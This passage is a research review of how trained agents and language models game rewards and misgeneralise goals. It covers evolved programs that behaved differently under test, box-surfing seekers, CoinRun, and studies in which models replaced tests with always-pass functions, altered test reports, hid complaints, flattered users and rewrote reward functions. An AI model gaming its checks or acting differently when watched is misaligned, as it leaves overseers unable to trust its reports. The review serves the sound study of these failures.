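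This is a measured failure at distance 1, the same task from a different starting state. It involves an exploit, whereas the Amidar test measured ordinary skill. The change was also very mild, since training episodes had begun with idle actions too, and the network failed on the kind of start it had trained on. By contrast, the robot arm that stacked Lego bricks coped well with random starts after training on them.

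The selection method probably explains the difference. Each copy played only one episode per round, so a copy that reached the bug from a lucky start went to the top of the ranking, and the starts from which it would have failed didn't lower its rank. Averaging over many starts might still have favored the unreliable exploit, because its average score was almost 16 times that of the best of the other two networks the researchers evolved for Q*bert in the same way. That network averaged 16,673 points, and its scores hardly varied.

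That steadier network also shows that evolved game players don't always fail when the starting conditions change. Legitimate play could be brittle in much the same way as the Q*bert exploit. In Breakout, the best network used a well-known legitimate strategy, knocking a hole in one side of the wall and sending the ball through it. From other starting conditions, the same network quickly lost with only a few points.

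### What the anecdotes leave out

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that evolution often games fitness functions, but it can't be used to estimate a rate. It is also poor evidence on whether the tricks transfer to other environments, because a researcher who moved a cheating creature to a second world and saw the trick fail would have had nothing surprising to submit.

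Researchers would probably have reported a creature that kept cheating in the second world, so the lack of such reports is slight evidence that this rarely happened. The evidence is only slight because almost nobody tested for it. When an exploit appeared, researchers usually patched it and returned to their original goal. Lehman and colleagues add that papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments. For example, in their soft-robot paper, Cheney and colleagues describe six common ways their robots moved but do not mention vibrating through the floor.

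A few of the stories offer hints about distances 1 and 2. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. By contrast, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots that reached a light by spinning towards it, and spinning was less affected by differences between individual robots than the standard steering method was. Both solutions did the task properly, in unexpected ways, so they are evidence about evolved behaviour in general and not about exploits.

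Charles Ofria's experiment comes closer. He wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, and to copy at full speed elsewhere. If a language model did this, researchers would want to know whether it was deliberate deception, but here selection had removed the programs that copied quickly during the test.

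Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, so the programs could no longer respond differently to it. Their copying rates still rose, because some programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, and so passed the test by chance. He succeeded by comparing each program's copying rate with its ancestors' in the normal environment and removing any that had become faster. The population had gamed two versions of the test, but it had to evolve further under the second version to do so. Testing for transfer would have required stopping evolution before changing the test.

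## Game agents tested outside their training levels

Researchers who studied ordinary skill in game-playing agents trained a network on one version of a game, fixed its weights, and scored it on another version. This procedure is called zero-shot transfer. Like the Lego arm, these agents started from random weights, so anything they carried into the new version came from training on the old one.

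### Breakout with small changes

Researchers often used Breakout for these tests because its parts are easy to rearrange. *Schema Networks* compares its own method with A3C, which trains one network on several copies of a game at once. After 200,000 frames of training on the standard game, an A3C agent averaged 0.60 points with the paddle a few pixels higher, while the paper's method averaged 41.42. With a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C averaged 9.55 and the paper's method 35.22. When the agents had to keep three balls in the air with no bricks to hit, A3C averaged −39.35 and the paper's method −0.11.

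The A3C scores are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include the same agent's score on the standard game. The agent may have lost nearly all its skill when the paddle was moved, or it may never have played well, since 200,000 frames is very little training for Breakout.

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) trained an A3C agent on standard Breakout for 43 million frames, after which it scored 302. They then added shapes or lines to the picture without changing how the ball, paddle and bricks behaved. The same network scored 3 with a rectangle added, 2 with green lines, and 0 with either diagonal lines or a square that moved from time to time.

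They also tried fine-tuning, that is, continuing the network's training on the altered game. They tested several versions, freezing some layers of the network and resetting others. At best, the trained network took as long to learn the altered game as one trained from scratch. In the version with the rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time. In Road Fighter, a driving game, an agent trained on the first level scored 0 on each of the later levels.

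Another of their experiments helps to explain the collapse in Breakout. They trained a second network to redraw each frame of the altered game to look like the standard one, and showed the redrawn frames to the original agent. With no further training, the agent scored between 300 and 362 on all four variants. They chose the redrawing network partly by the scores it produced, which inflates these scores a little. The agent had kept its skill at Breakout but could use it only when the screen looked like the standard game.

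An exploit learned by such a network would presumably disappear and return in the same way. So if an agent that works from pixels stops using an exploit when the game changes, it may simply not recognise the scene.

### Partial transfer between 24 versions

Some Breakout agents did much better. The original Atari game came with 24 official variants, which combine two paddle widths, three sets of rules and four options for the ball and wall. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) trained specialist agents on each variant for 200 million steps, then tested them on all the others. The table shows some results for the agents trained on the standard game.

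| Change from the standard game | Standard-game agent | Specialist | Standard-game agent's score as a share of the specialist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a quarter narrower | 86 | 156 | 55% |
| Player can steer the ball in flight | 212 | 420 | 51% |
| Narrower paddle and steering | 51 | 398 | 13% |
| Bricks invisible until one is hit | 22 | 247 | 9% |
| Ball passes through bricks | 317 | 386 | 82% |
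| Timed game with one wall | 117 | 72 | 163% |

On 19 of the 23 unfamiliar variants, the standard-game agent scored more than half as much as the specialist. Changes that the agent could handle separately, such as the narrower paddle and the steering, could ruin its play when combined. The 163 per cent in the timed game overstates how well the agent played, because the specialists there played badly. Rusu and colleagues found the specialists' poor play surprising, since the ball and paddle work as they do in the standard game and the screen differs only in showing the time instead of the score.

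Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. When steering was available, the standard-game agent got 51 per cent of the steering specialist's score. On the standard game, the steering specialist got only 19 per cent of the standard-game agent's score, probably because it had come to depend on steering.

Fine-tuning also worked. On 22 of the 23 new variants, the standard-game agent scored higher after 10 million steps of further training on that variant than a new network trained for the same number of steps. This is nearly the opposite of what Gamrian and Goldberg found. The two studies used different learning algorithms and different amounts of training. Rusu and colleagues also made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Neither study tested which of these differences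 mattered, but together they show that one game agent's failure to transfer doesn't mean all game agents will fail.

All these agents were playing Breakout properly, and the variants weren't designed to contain a scoring flaw. The best-known transfer test on agents that had found exploits used a game of hide-and-seek.

### The seekers that surfed on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), researchers at OpenAI and Google trained a team of hiders against a team of seekers in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

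The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in, so the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them. After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a nearby box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps.

This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself in any direction whether or not it was touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box and ride it across the floor. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

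Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment. In another, some hiders ran away from the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. Surfing is a borderline case of specification gaming, since the seekers found the hiders as they were supposed to, but by an unintended method. The flaw was in the physics, as it was for Sims's twitching swimmers.

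Surfing must also have been more robust than the Q*bert exploit, which usually failed after a short delay at the start of the game. The number and shape of the boxes, the walls, and everyone's starting position changed from one game of hide-and-seek to the next, so a seeker that could surf from only one arrangement would rarely have had the chance. This variety may also have been needed for surfing to emerge. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the rest of the layout, surfing never appeared, and the agents got through only two of the usual six stages of strategy.

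### What the hide-and-seek tests scored

To find out what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of object and the same actions:

- counting how many boxes had moved out of sight on each side;
- finding and locking a box, then returning to the starting point;
- locking four boxes in an order the agent had to discover;
- moving boxes to marked sites;
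- building a shelter around a cylinder.

For the counting task, the researchers kept the old network fixed and trained only a new output layer to read its memory. For the other tasks, they replaced the last layer with random weights and trained the agent on each task. They compared the results with those of new networks and of networks previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of the five tasks, but slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents at counting. They learned the shelter-building task more slowly than new networks and ended up no better, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues say the differences were "not drastic" and suggest that what the agents had learned was "entangled" and hard to fine-tune. They think the agents probably reused some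 ways of representing the scene, but not whole skills such as building a shelter.

Among agents saved at each of the six stages, those from the last stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. But on the two building tasks, first-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones.

The researchers didn't test for the exploits in any of these tasks. Four of the five had no ramps, so agents couldn't climb onto a box and surf. The fifth, locking four boxes, had ramps, and agents needed to get over walls, so surfing may have been possible. But the score depended on locking the boxes and on distance to the next target, and the researchers don't report how the agents crossed the walls.

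The researchers compared scores on the five tasks. A good test of whether surfing carried over would have been to put agents saved before and after surfing appeared in a new world with ramps and boxes, and count how often each one surfed.

They came closer when they ran the trained teams, without further training, in games with more hiders, ramps or boxes than before. The hiders' reward fell only gradually. The seekers may well have kept surfing in these games, but we can't tell from the hiders' reward, because it depends on everything both teams do.

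### The coin at the right-hand end

CoinRun provides much clearer evidence that an agent trained from scratch can carry an unwanted habit into new levels. In this platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates as many different levels as the researchers want.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

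Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and gave exact rates. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but an agent can often run into the coin by accident. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it in 55.50 per cent.

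The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from dying or getting stuck less often. Armstrong and colleagues also examined its behavior. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than this estimate, so the coin may have slightly influenced their behavior. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable because they scored success differently.

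Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced how often agents went past it to the end of the level, and more variation reduced this further. The agents were evidently able to learn to seek the coin, but they did not need to when it was at the far right of every training level.

Armstrong and colleagues were testing a proprietary method for correcting the mistake without any reward from the new levels. Their program compared images from the new levels with images from training and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the coin, and the agent then trained on the program's estimate of that goal. It got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, up from 59.13 per cent.

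### What the agents were pursuing

The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall that always stood beside the coin, rather than just running right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right.

The agent also had a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and helped to guide training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. Calling "run right" the agent's goal summarises its behaviour well, but the network need not have contained a single representation of that goal, since the part that chose actions favoured moving right while the critic favoured a particular place.

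The same thing happened in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on levels where keys were scarce. On levels where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

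*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a more damaging example. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. During training it had a partner that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then substituted a partner that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and kept losing points, although it could observe its rewards. An agent wandering at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

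Shah and colleagues also tested the agent with its view turned upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It had lost the ability to play, much like the Breakout agent faced with a new rectangle, whereas with the misleading partner it still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal.

### A wrong goal under a correct reward

Both groups call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from specification gaming. The CoinRun reward had no flaw, since it gave points for getting the coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted.

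CoinRun's reward cannot be hacked under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Its proxy and true rewards are the same, so no change of policy can raise one and lower the other.

The trouble comes from a third reward, which no one wrote down. Call it B, and let it pay out when the agent reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels, reaching the end and getting the coin are the same event, so a policy that is good for B is equally good for the intended reward R. On the test levels they come apart. Following the formal definition that Armstrong and colleagues give, an agent misgeneralises if it behaves

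- on the training levels, like an agent maximising B and also like one maximising R;
- on the test levels, like an agent maximising B but unlike one maximising R.

The looping boat gained points from its exploit, but the CoinRun agent misses out on points when it runs past a coin, and nothing in its reward encourages it to do so.

Training on more varied levels fixed most of the problem in CoinRun because running right then earned less reward than getting the coin. The same remedy would not work for the boat if every racecourse had a lagoon with reappearing targets, and it would probably make the agent better at finding lagoons.

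Every reward the CoinRun agent received during training was correct. The designers' mistake was choosing training levels that didn't distinguish the two goals.

### How much this changes the picture of older agents

CoinRun shows that an agent trained from scratch can learn something general. The agent learned to run right, which worked in thousands of levels it had never seen, and it kept doing so after this stopped earning the reward. This is transfer to a variant of the same environment, or distance 2 on the four-distance scale. Unlike in the Breakout results, the behaviour that transferred was one the designers didn't want.

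Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for this kind of failure. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. Without enough variety, agents tend to memorise action sequences that fail when anything changes. That fits the Q*bert agent, which trained on a single game with only slightly different starts. Its exploit may have been fragile because of this narrow training, not because exploits in older agents were inevitably fragile.

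If so, an agent trained on thousands of generated racecourses, each with a lagoon of reappearing targets, might learn to find and circle such targets on any new course. Like a version of GenProg that recorded which changes had worked, the agent would need no concept of cheating to do this.

The CoinRun agent's habit still spread much less far than the behavior reported in language models. Running right worked in the new levels because they had the same controls, similar pictures and an end on the right. Distance 3 requires the habit to help in a different game with a different flaw, and it did not. At distance 4, running past a coin is a mistake about the task, and it would probably not make an agent more likely to do harm elsewhere, even if the agent had the means.

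The CoinRun method could also be used to study an exploit, but none of the Breakout, hide-and-seek or CoinRun studies did this. Researchers would build a scoring flaw into many different levels, train an agent until it used the flaw reliably, and then test it on new levels that kept the flaw's surroundings but not the flaw. If a boat-racing agent kept circling in lagoons where the targets no longer reappeared, the exploit would have become a habit.

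## Language models that learn one hack and then use others

No one tested the looping boat or the box-surfing seekers in a second game with a different flaw. Since 2024, researchers have run this kind of test on language models by training a model to exploit certain flawed rewards, then giving it tasks where hacking requires a different exploit (distance 3). In most of these experiments, the model hacks the new tasks more often than it did before that training.

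A language model that learns one hack might go on to use others for several reasons. It may have learned a general concept, such as cheating or pleasing a grader, that applies wherever there is a score. It may have learned a reusable step, such as working out what the grader checks, without connecting it to dishonesty. Or the new prompts may look like the old ones, so the model carries on as before, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right.

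### Flattery in training, worse hacks in testing

The first experiments were in the 2024 post on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of its four training sets rewarded the model for agreeing with the user, one about opinions and the other about facts. The third rewarded it for telling people what they already believed about some events, even when the prompt showed that those beliefs were wrong. In the fourth, the prompt listed the points the grader would give each answer to a quiz question, and the correct answer did not get the most.

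In two of the four test sets, the model chose between a decent action and an unethical one that would earn it approval or reward. In the third, it chose between a sound program and one written only to pass the listed tests, which included a wrong test. In the fourth, it sorted someone's email and scored a point for hiding a complaint about the model's behaviour.

The researchers used a simple kind of reinforcement learning called expert iteration. The model wrote five answers to each training question, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. They fine-tuned the model on the answers they had kept, and repeated the process 15 times. Suppose a hack scores 1, any other answer scores 0, and the model hacks with probability p. The kept answer is then a hack with probability

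1 − (1 − p)⁵.

If the model hacks a fifth of the time, about 67 per cent of the kept answers are hacks. If fine-tuning made the model hack at that rate, over 99 per cent of the next round's kept answers would be hacks. Real fine-tuning moves a model only part of the way to that rate, but the example shows how a model that hacks occasionally can come to hack most of the time without anyone writing a hack for it to copy.

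The rise in hacking, 2.6-fold on average, varied widely across the test sets. Hacking rose by 19 percentage points when the model chose between programs but by only 1 point when it sorted email.

The model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. After training, it more often considered what the other person believed and how its answer would be evaluated. The researchers suggest that training reinforced this reasoning because it increased reward on all the training sets, and that the reasoning then helped on new tasks. If so, the model could reuse a reasoning step on new tasks without having a concept of cheating. This explanation also fits the uneven results, since the model was told in the programming prompt that only the tests would count, whereas the example email prompt did not mention a score. Still, these are only two of the four test sets, and they differ in many other ways.

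In another experiment, the researchers put 20 high-scoring answers in the prompt without changing the model's weights. When the answers included written reasoning, the model hacked more on whichever of the four training sets the answers left out, but this transferred little to the test sets. So at least some of the connection between the milder hacks existed before any training on them.

The researchers also found that fine-tuning on honest answers increased hacking in most settings, perhaps because any further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Compared with baselines that accounted for this, fine-tuning a model to imitate hacks still raised the hacking rate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.

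According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and the models then rewrote their own reward functions in under 1 per cent of trials. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that when Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on toy conversations containing reward hacks, the hacking spread to unseen and more realistic tasks, but only some of the models became broadly misaligned.

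### From minor harm to serious harm

The 2024 tasks were multiple-choice questions that were easy to hack. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (Dunn, 2025) used 8,993 longer tasks written by a language model. Each prompt gives the model a job, explains how its reward will be calculated, lists the commands it can use, and makes clear that the available hack is unethical and forbidden. The model replies once with the commands to run. Code written for each task then checks whether the reply earned a high reward through misconduct without being penalised.

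Dunn fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks where hacking did only minor harm, with one high-scoring answer for each. On tasks where hacking did serious harm, fine-tuning raised the model's rate of successful hacking from 28 to 78 per cent. Training only on tasks without oversight also increased hacking on tasks where the model had to avoid detection, from 23 to 50 per cent.

A model that had become generally worse behaved might produce the same figures. To test for this, Dunn had a language model make small changes to some tasks so that honest behaviour earned the most reward. These non-hackable tasks made up about half of each test. Dunn reports that the fine-tuned models did not misbehave on them in the way expected if general misalignment were the whole explanation.

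Faulty tasks weaken this control. Human contractors examined 25 hackable and 25 non-hackable tasks and found that 22 of the hackable ones worked as intended, but only 16 of the non-hackable ones did. With so few checked, the true share of sound hackable tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. Even if it were 70 per cent, faulty tasks could hardly account for a rise of 50 points. But with about a third of the non-hackable tasks unreliable, it's hard to be sure how selective the hacking was.

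The contractors also rated harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Tasks meant to be "very minor" averaged 2.2 and those meant to be "very serious" averaged 4.1, so the difference in harm was large but smaller than planned.

The smaller GPT-4.1-mini also hacked more on serious-harm tasks after fine-tuning, but the increase was smaller than in GPT-4.1. Dunn treats this as weak evidence that hacking may spread more in larger models. The evidence comes from two models in one family, and a larger model may just be better at working out how to hack an unfamiliar task.

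All the tasks share one structure, which Dunn lists as a limitation. A model could do well on all of them by following a single rule: read how the reward is calculated, find the commands that raise it, and ignore the prohibition. This rule doesn't take the amount of harm into account, and the training examples gave the model no reason to stop short of serious harm.

OpenAI had, however, already trained GPT-4.1 to avoid harm. The model still hacked 28 per cent of the serious-harm tasks before fine-tuning, so the 750 examples may have weakened its restraint more than they taught it to cheat. Other models' hacking rates without fine-tuning varied widely. OpenAI's o4-mini successfully hacked over half of the serious-harm tasks with oversight, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hacked fewer than a tenth. Some models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, which may have affected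 their behaviour.

### Countdown-Code and its two scores

Dunn's models imitated hacks that another model had written. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how hacking arises when reinforcement learning follows imitation, as it often does in practice.

Their environment is based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test that checks the answer. It has to return edited versions of both, which means that it can cheat by changing the problem or the test. Each attempt gets two scores:

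- the proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and 0 otherwise;
- the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, and 0 otherwise.

An attempt counts as a hack if it gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Training uses the proxy reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The true reward takes almost no compute to calculate, so no one has to judge whether the model cheated.

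Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, though they could have used the same exploits.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six honest models on worked answers by o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept only answers that passed the returned test, as developers commonly do, but these included some in which o4-mini had cheated after failing to find a solution. The cheating answers made up about 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

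After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B took up hacking within about 100 steps and ended with hacking rates above 96 per cent. Their true reward fell as they stopped doing arithmetic they had been able to do. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and those of two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

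To test whether fine-tuning of any kind had made the models more prone to hacking, Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again without the cheating examples. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any condition. So the small number of cheating examples was responsible for the hacking.

A larger share of cheating examples had a stronger effect. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models whose hacking rate had stayed below 20 per cent, reached about 80 per cent when cheating examples made up 5 per cent or more of a 2,000-example set. The two other small models tested this way hacked less with 5 per cent cheating examples than with 10 or 20 per cent.

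The examples seem to have passed on a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's answers, almost always replaced the test with one that accepts anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. In one problem it failed to make 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could make. This difference would be expected if imitation teaches a specific trick, although the two models also differ in size.

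### From arithmetic to other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and on harder problems from LeetCode. Each prompt included up to three of a problem's tests and left out the rest. Another language model, instructed not to count ordinary bugs as hacks, judged whether each answer was written just to pass the visible tests, for example by storing their expected results. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human judges.

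The researchers report hacks as a share of the answers that passed the visible tests. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 4 per cent before this training to 41 per cent after it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3 to 38 per cent. Qwen3-8B was still at 3 per cent after imitating o4-mini and reached 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning. On LeetCode, the three models finished between 10 and 14 per cent.

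This measure can rise because a model hacks more or because it solves fewer problems honestly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from about 1 hack per 24 other passing answers to about 7 per 10, roughly a 17-fold increase. Lost skill could explain part of that increase, but only a severe loss could explain all of it.

A further experiment links the spread more closely to the hacking in training. When the researchers penalised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for hacking the arithmetic game, larger penalties also reduced hacking elsewhere, from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCode.

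Khalifa and colleagues point out that the models changed their exploit between settings, from replacing the test to storing its expected results. They conclude that the models had generalised a "disposition" to exploit proxy rewards, not a specific technique.

However, the two settings look very much alike. The HumanEval prompt repeats much of the arithmetic prompt's wording. In both, the model is given a solution file and a test file, is asked for edited versions of both, and is told that it will be rewarded only if the test passes. After thousands of attempts in which it saw this wording and then cheated, a model might cheat when it sees the wording again but behave normally if the same problem were phrased differently. Rewording the HumanEval prompt would be an easy way to test this.

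The exploits are also more similar than they sound. In the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to replace the checking function with one that always returns the same verdict. In one HumanEval answer, it made nearly the same edit to the function it was supposed to write, replacing it with one that always returns the same number and adding the comment "We override the implementation to make the test pass".

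An example from Qwen3-8B is harder to explain this way. The model wrote a separate case for each visible test and stored the expected result in it, which it would not have needed to do to cheat at the arithmetic game. Explaining this seems to require a reusable idea, such as making the visible test pass by any means. But that idea is still about tests, so it needn't be a concept of cheating that would also cover lying to a customer.

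### Transfer between very different hacks

Similar prompts are a less likely explanation when the hacks have little in common. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, and that training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

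A trick for passing a programming test doesn't help a model decide whether to give in to a user who disputes a correct answer, so this result is the best evidence among these studies for a broad link between hacks. The evidence is limited because the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning, and honest training on code might also have made the model more sycophantic, just as honest fine-tuning increased hacking in GPT-3.5. The training also rewarded the model for escaping a detector of exploits, so it may have learned more than how to game code.

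### Being able to hack and doing it unasked

A model can learn how to find exploits without becoming more inclined to use them. The research group EleutherAI used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit to distinguish the ability from the inclination. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the group fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent of the new exploits when the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25 per cent of them, while Qwen used less than 5 per cent.

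Qwen and GPT-OSS were fine-tuned on the same examples and given the same test problems, but they hacked without being asked at different rates. Similar prompts and reusable tricks therefore can't fully explain the hacking. The difference must come partly from the models themselves, perhaps from their pretraining or their developers' later training. EleutherAI did not establish which. It did find that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

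Qwen's low rate is consistent with Countdown-Code, where only 3 per cent of Qwen3-8B's passing HumanEval answers were hacks after imitation training, and the model began to hack more during reinforcement learning. But when EleutherAI also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to.

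### What happens when the flaw moves

Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers repair an evaluator and further training adapts the model to the repaired one. Beigi, Jin and Huang ran a small version of this cycle in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems whose incomplete tests could be exploited in three ways. Once the model was hacking about 40 per cent of the time, they made copies of it, closed two of the three exploits in each copy's environment, and continued training.

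Each copy switched to the exploit that still worked. After 60 more steps, that exploit appeared in 49 to 61 per cent of answers, depending on which one had been left open. The switch need not involve a general skill, because the original model had trained with all three exploits available and ordinary reinforcement learning will favour whichever is still rewarded. GenProg's evolving repairs would presumably do the same if someone blocked one way of cheating and left another open. Opening a fourth exploit, unlike any the model had used, would have been a better test of whether it had learned a general skill.

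Beigi and colleagues trained another copy of the model for 80 steps on a reward that measured correct solutions, and its hacking rate fell to 3 per cent. When they restored the flawed reward, the rate was back at 25 per cent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The correct reward had reduced the hacking without erasing what the model had learned.

The model had also learned to distinguish passing the tests from solving the problem, which the boat agent had no way to do. Beigi and colleagues showed it the same set of hacked answers at different stages of training. At step 40, it defended 82 per cent of them as correct. By step 200, it defended 14 per cent and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong. In one example, it noted that its answer did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

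The researchers also looked for directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to judging correctness, predicting what the tests would accept, and reasoning about exploits. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved. But it also reduced the number of partly correct answers that passed the flawed tests and increased the number of ordinary failures. The directions therefore seem to relate more to passing the tests, honestly or not, than to cheating specifically.

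## From hacked coding tests to unrelated misbehaviour: the UK reproduction

Nearly all the tests of transfer between hacks had a score that cheating could raise, but misbehaviour at distance 4 has no such score. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward-hack in the company's own coding environments also showed misalignment in tests unrelated to code. They found no rise in misalignment when they taught models about the exploits through invented articles but did not reward any hacking.

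Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarise the report this way in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in March 2026. The paper also describes their attempt to reproduce the result. Outsiders don't have the weights of Anthropic's Claude models or the details of their training, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for other models. The UK team rebuilt the experiment with openly available models, coding problems and software.

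### Three ways to pass without solving the problem

The team used two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, because its developers publish versions of the model from every stage of training. They also used the 20-billion and 120-billion versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

The researchers trained the models on competitive programming problems, removing the easier ones until Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5 per cent of the rest. They left three exploits open. A program could make its answer count as equal to anything the tests compared it with, stop early while signalling success, or alter the test report to show failures as passes.

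An answer earned 1 point for setting out its reasoning in the required format, and another 4 if it also passed the tests. In a later post, UK AISI put the models' honest success rate on such problems below 2 per cent. An honest answer in the right format would therefore average less than 1 + 4 × 0.02 = 1.08 points, while a hack in the right format earned 5.

Training can reward a hack only after the model has tried one. The method compares several answers to the same problem and skips the problem if they all earn the same reward. If one answer in 500 is a hack and no other answer passes, a group of 8 answers contains a hack about 1.6 per cent of the time, and a group of 32 about 6 per cent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without help.

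Golechha and colleagues told their models about the exploits in two ways. In the prompted version, they described the exploits in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In a separate set of runs, they tried other wordings, including "please hack" prompts. The other version used synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a model a piece of knowledge by training it on invented articles. The team generated about 70,000 fake news stories, research papers and blog posts about the exploits, written to neither stress nor play down any connection between reward hacking and misalignment.

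The Olmo models were trained on these documents before any training to act as assistants, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training. All four were then briefly trained to follow instructions before the reinforcement learning, where the prompts no longer mentioned the exploits.

The models learned the exploits from the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned the specific exploits 25 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for models that had not been given the documents. But they still hardly ever used the exploits unasked, and the researchers had to sample larger groups of answers to get the hacking started.

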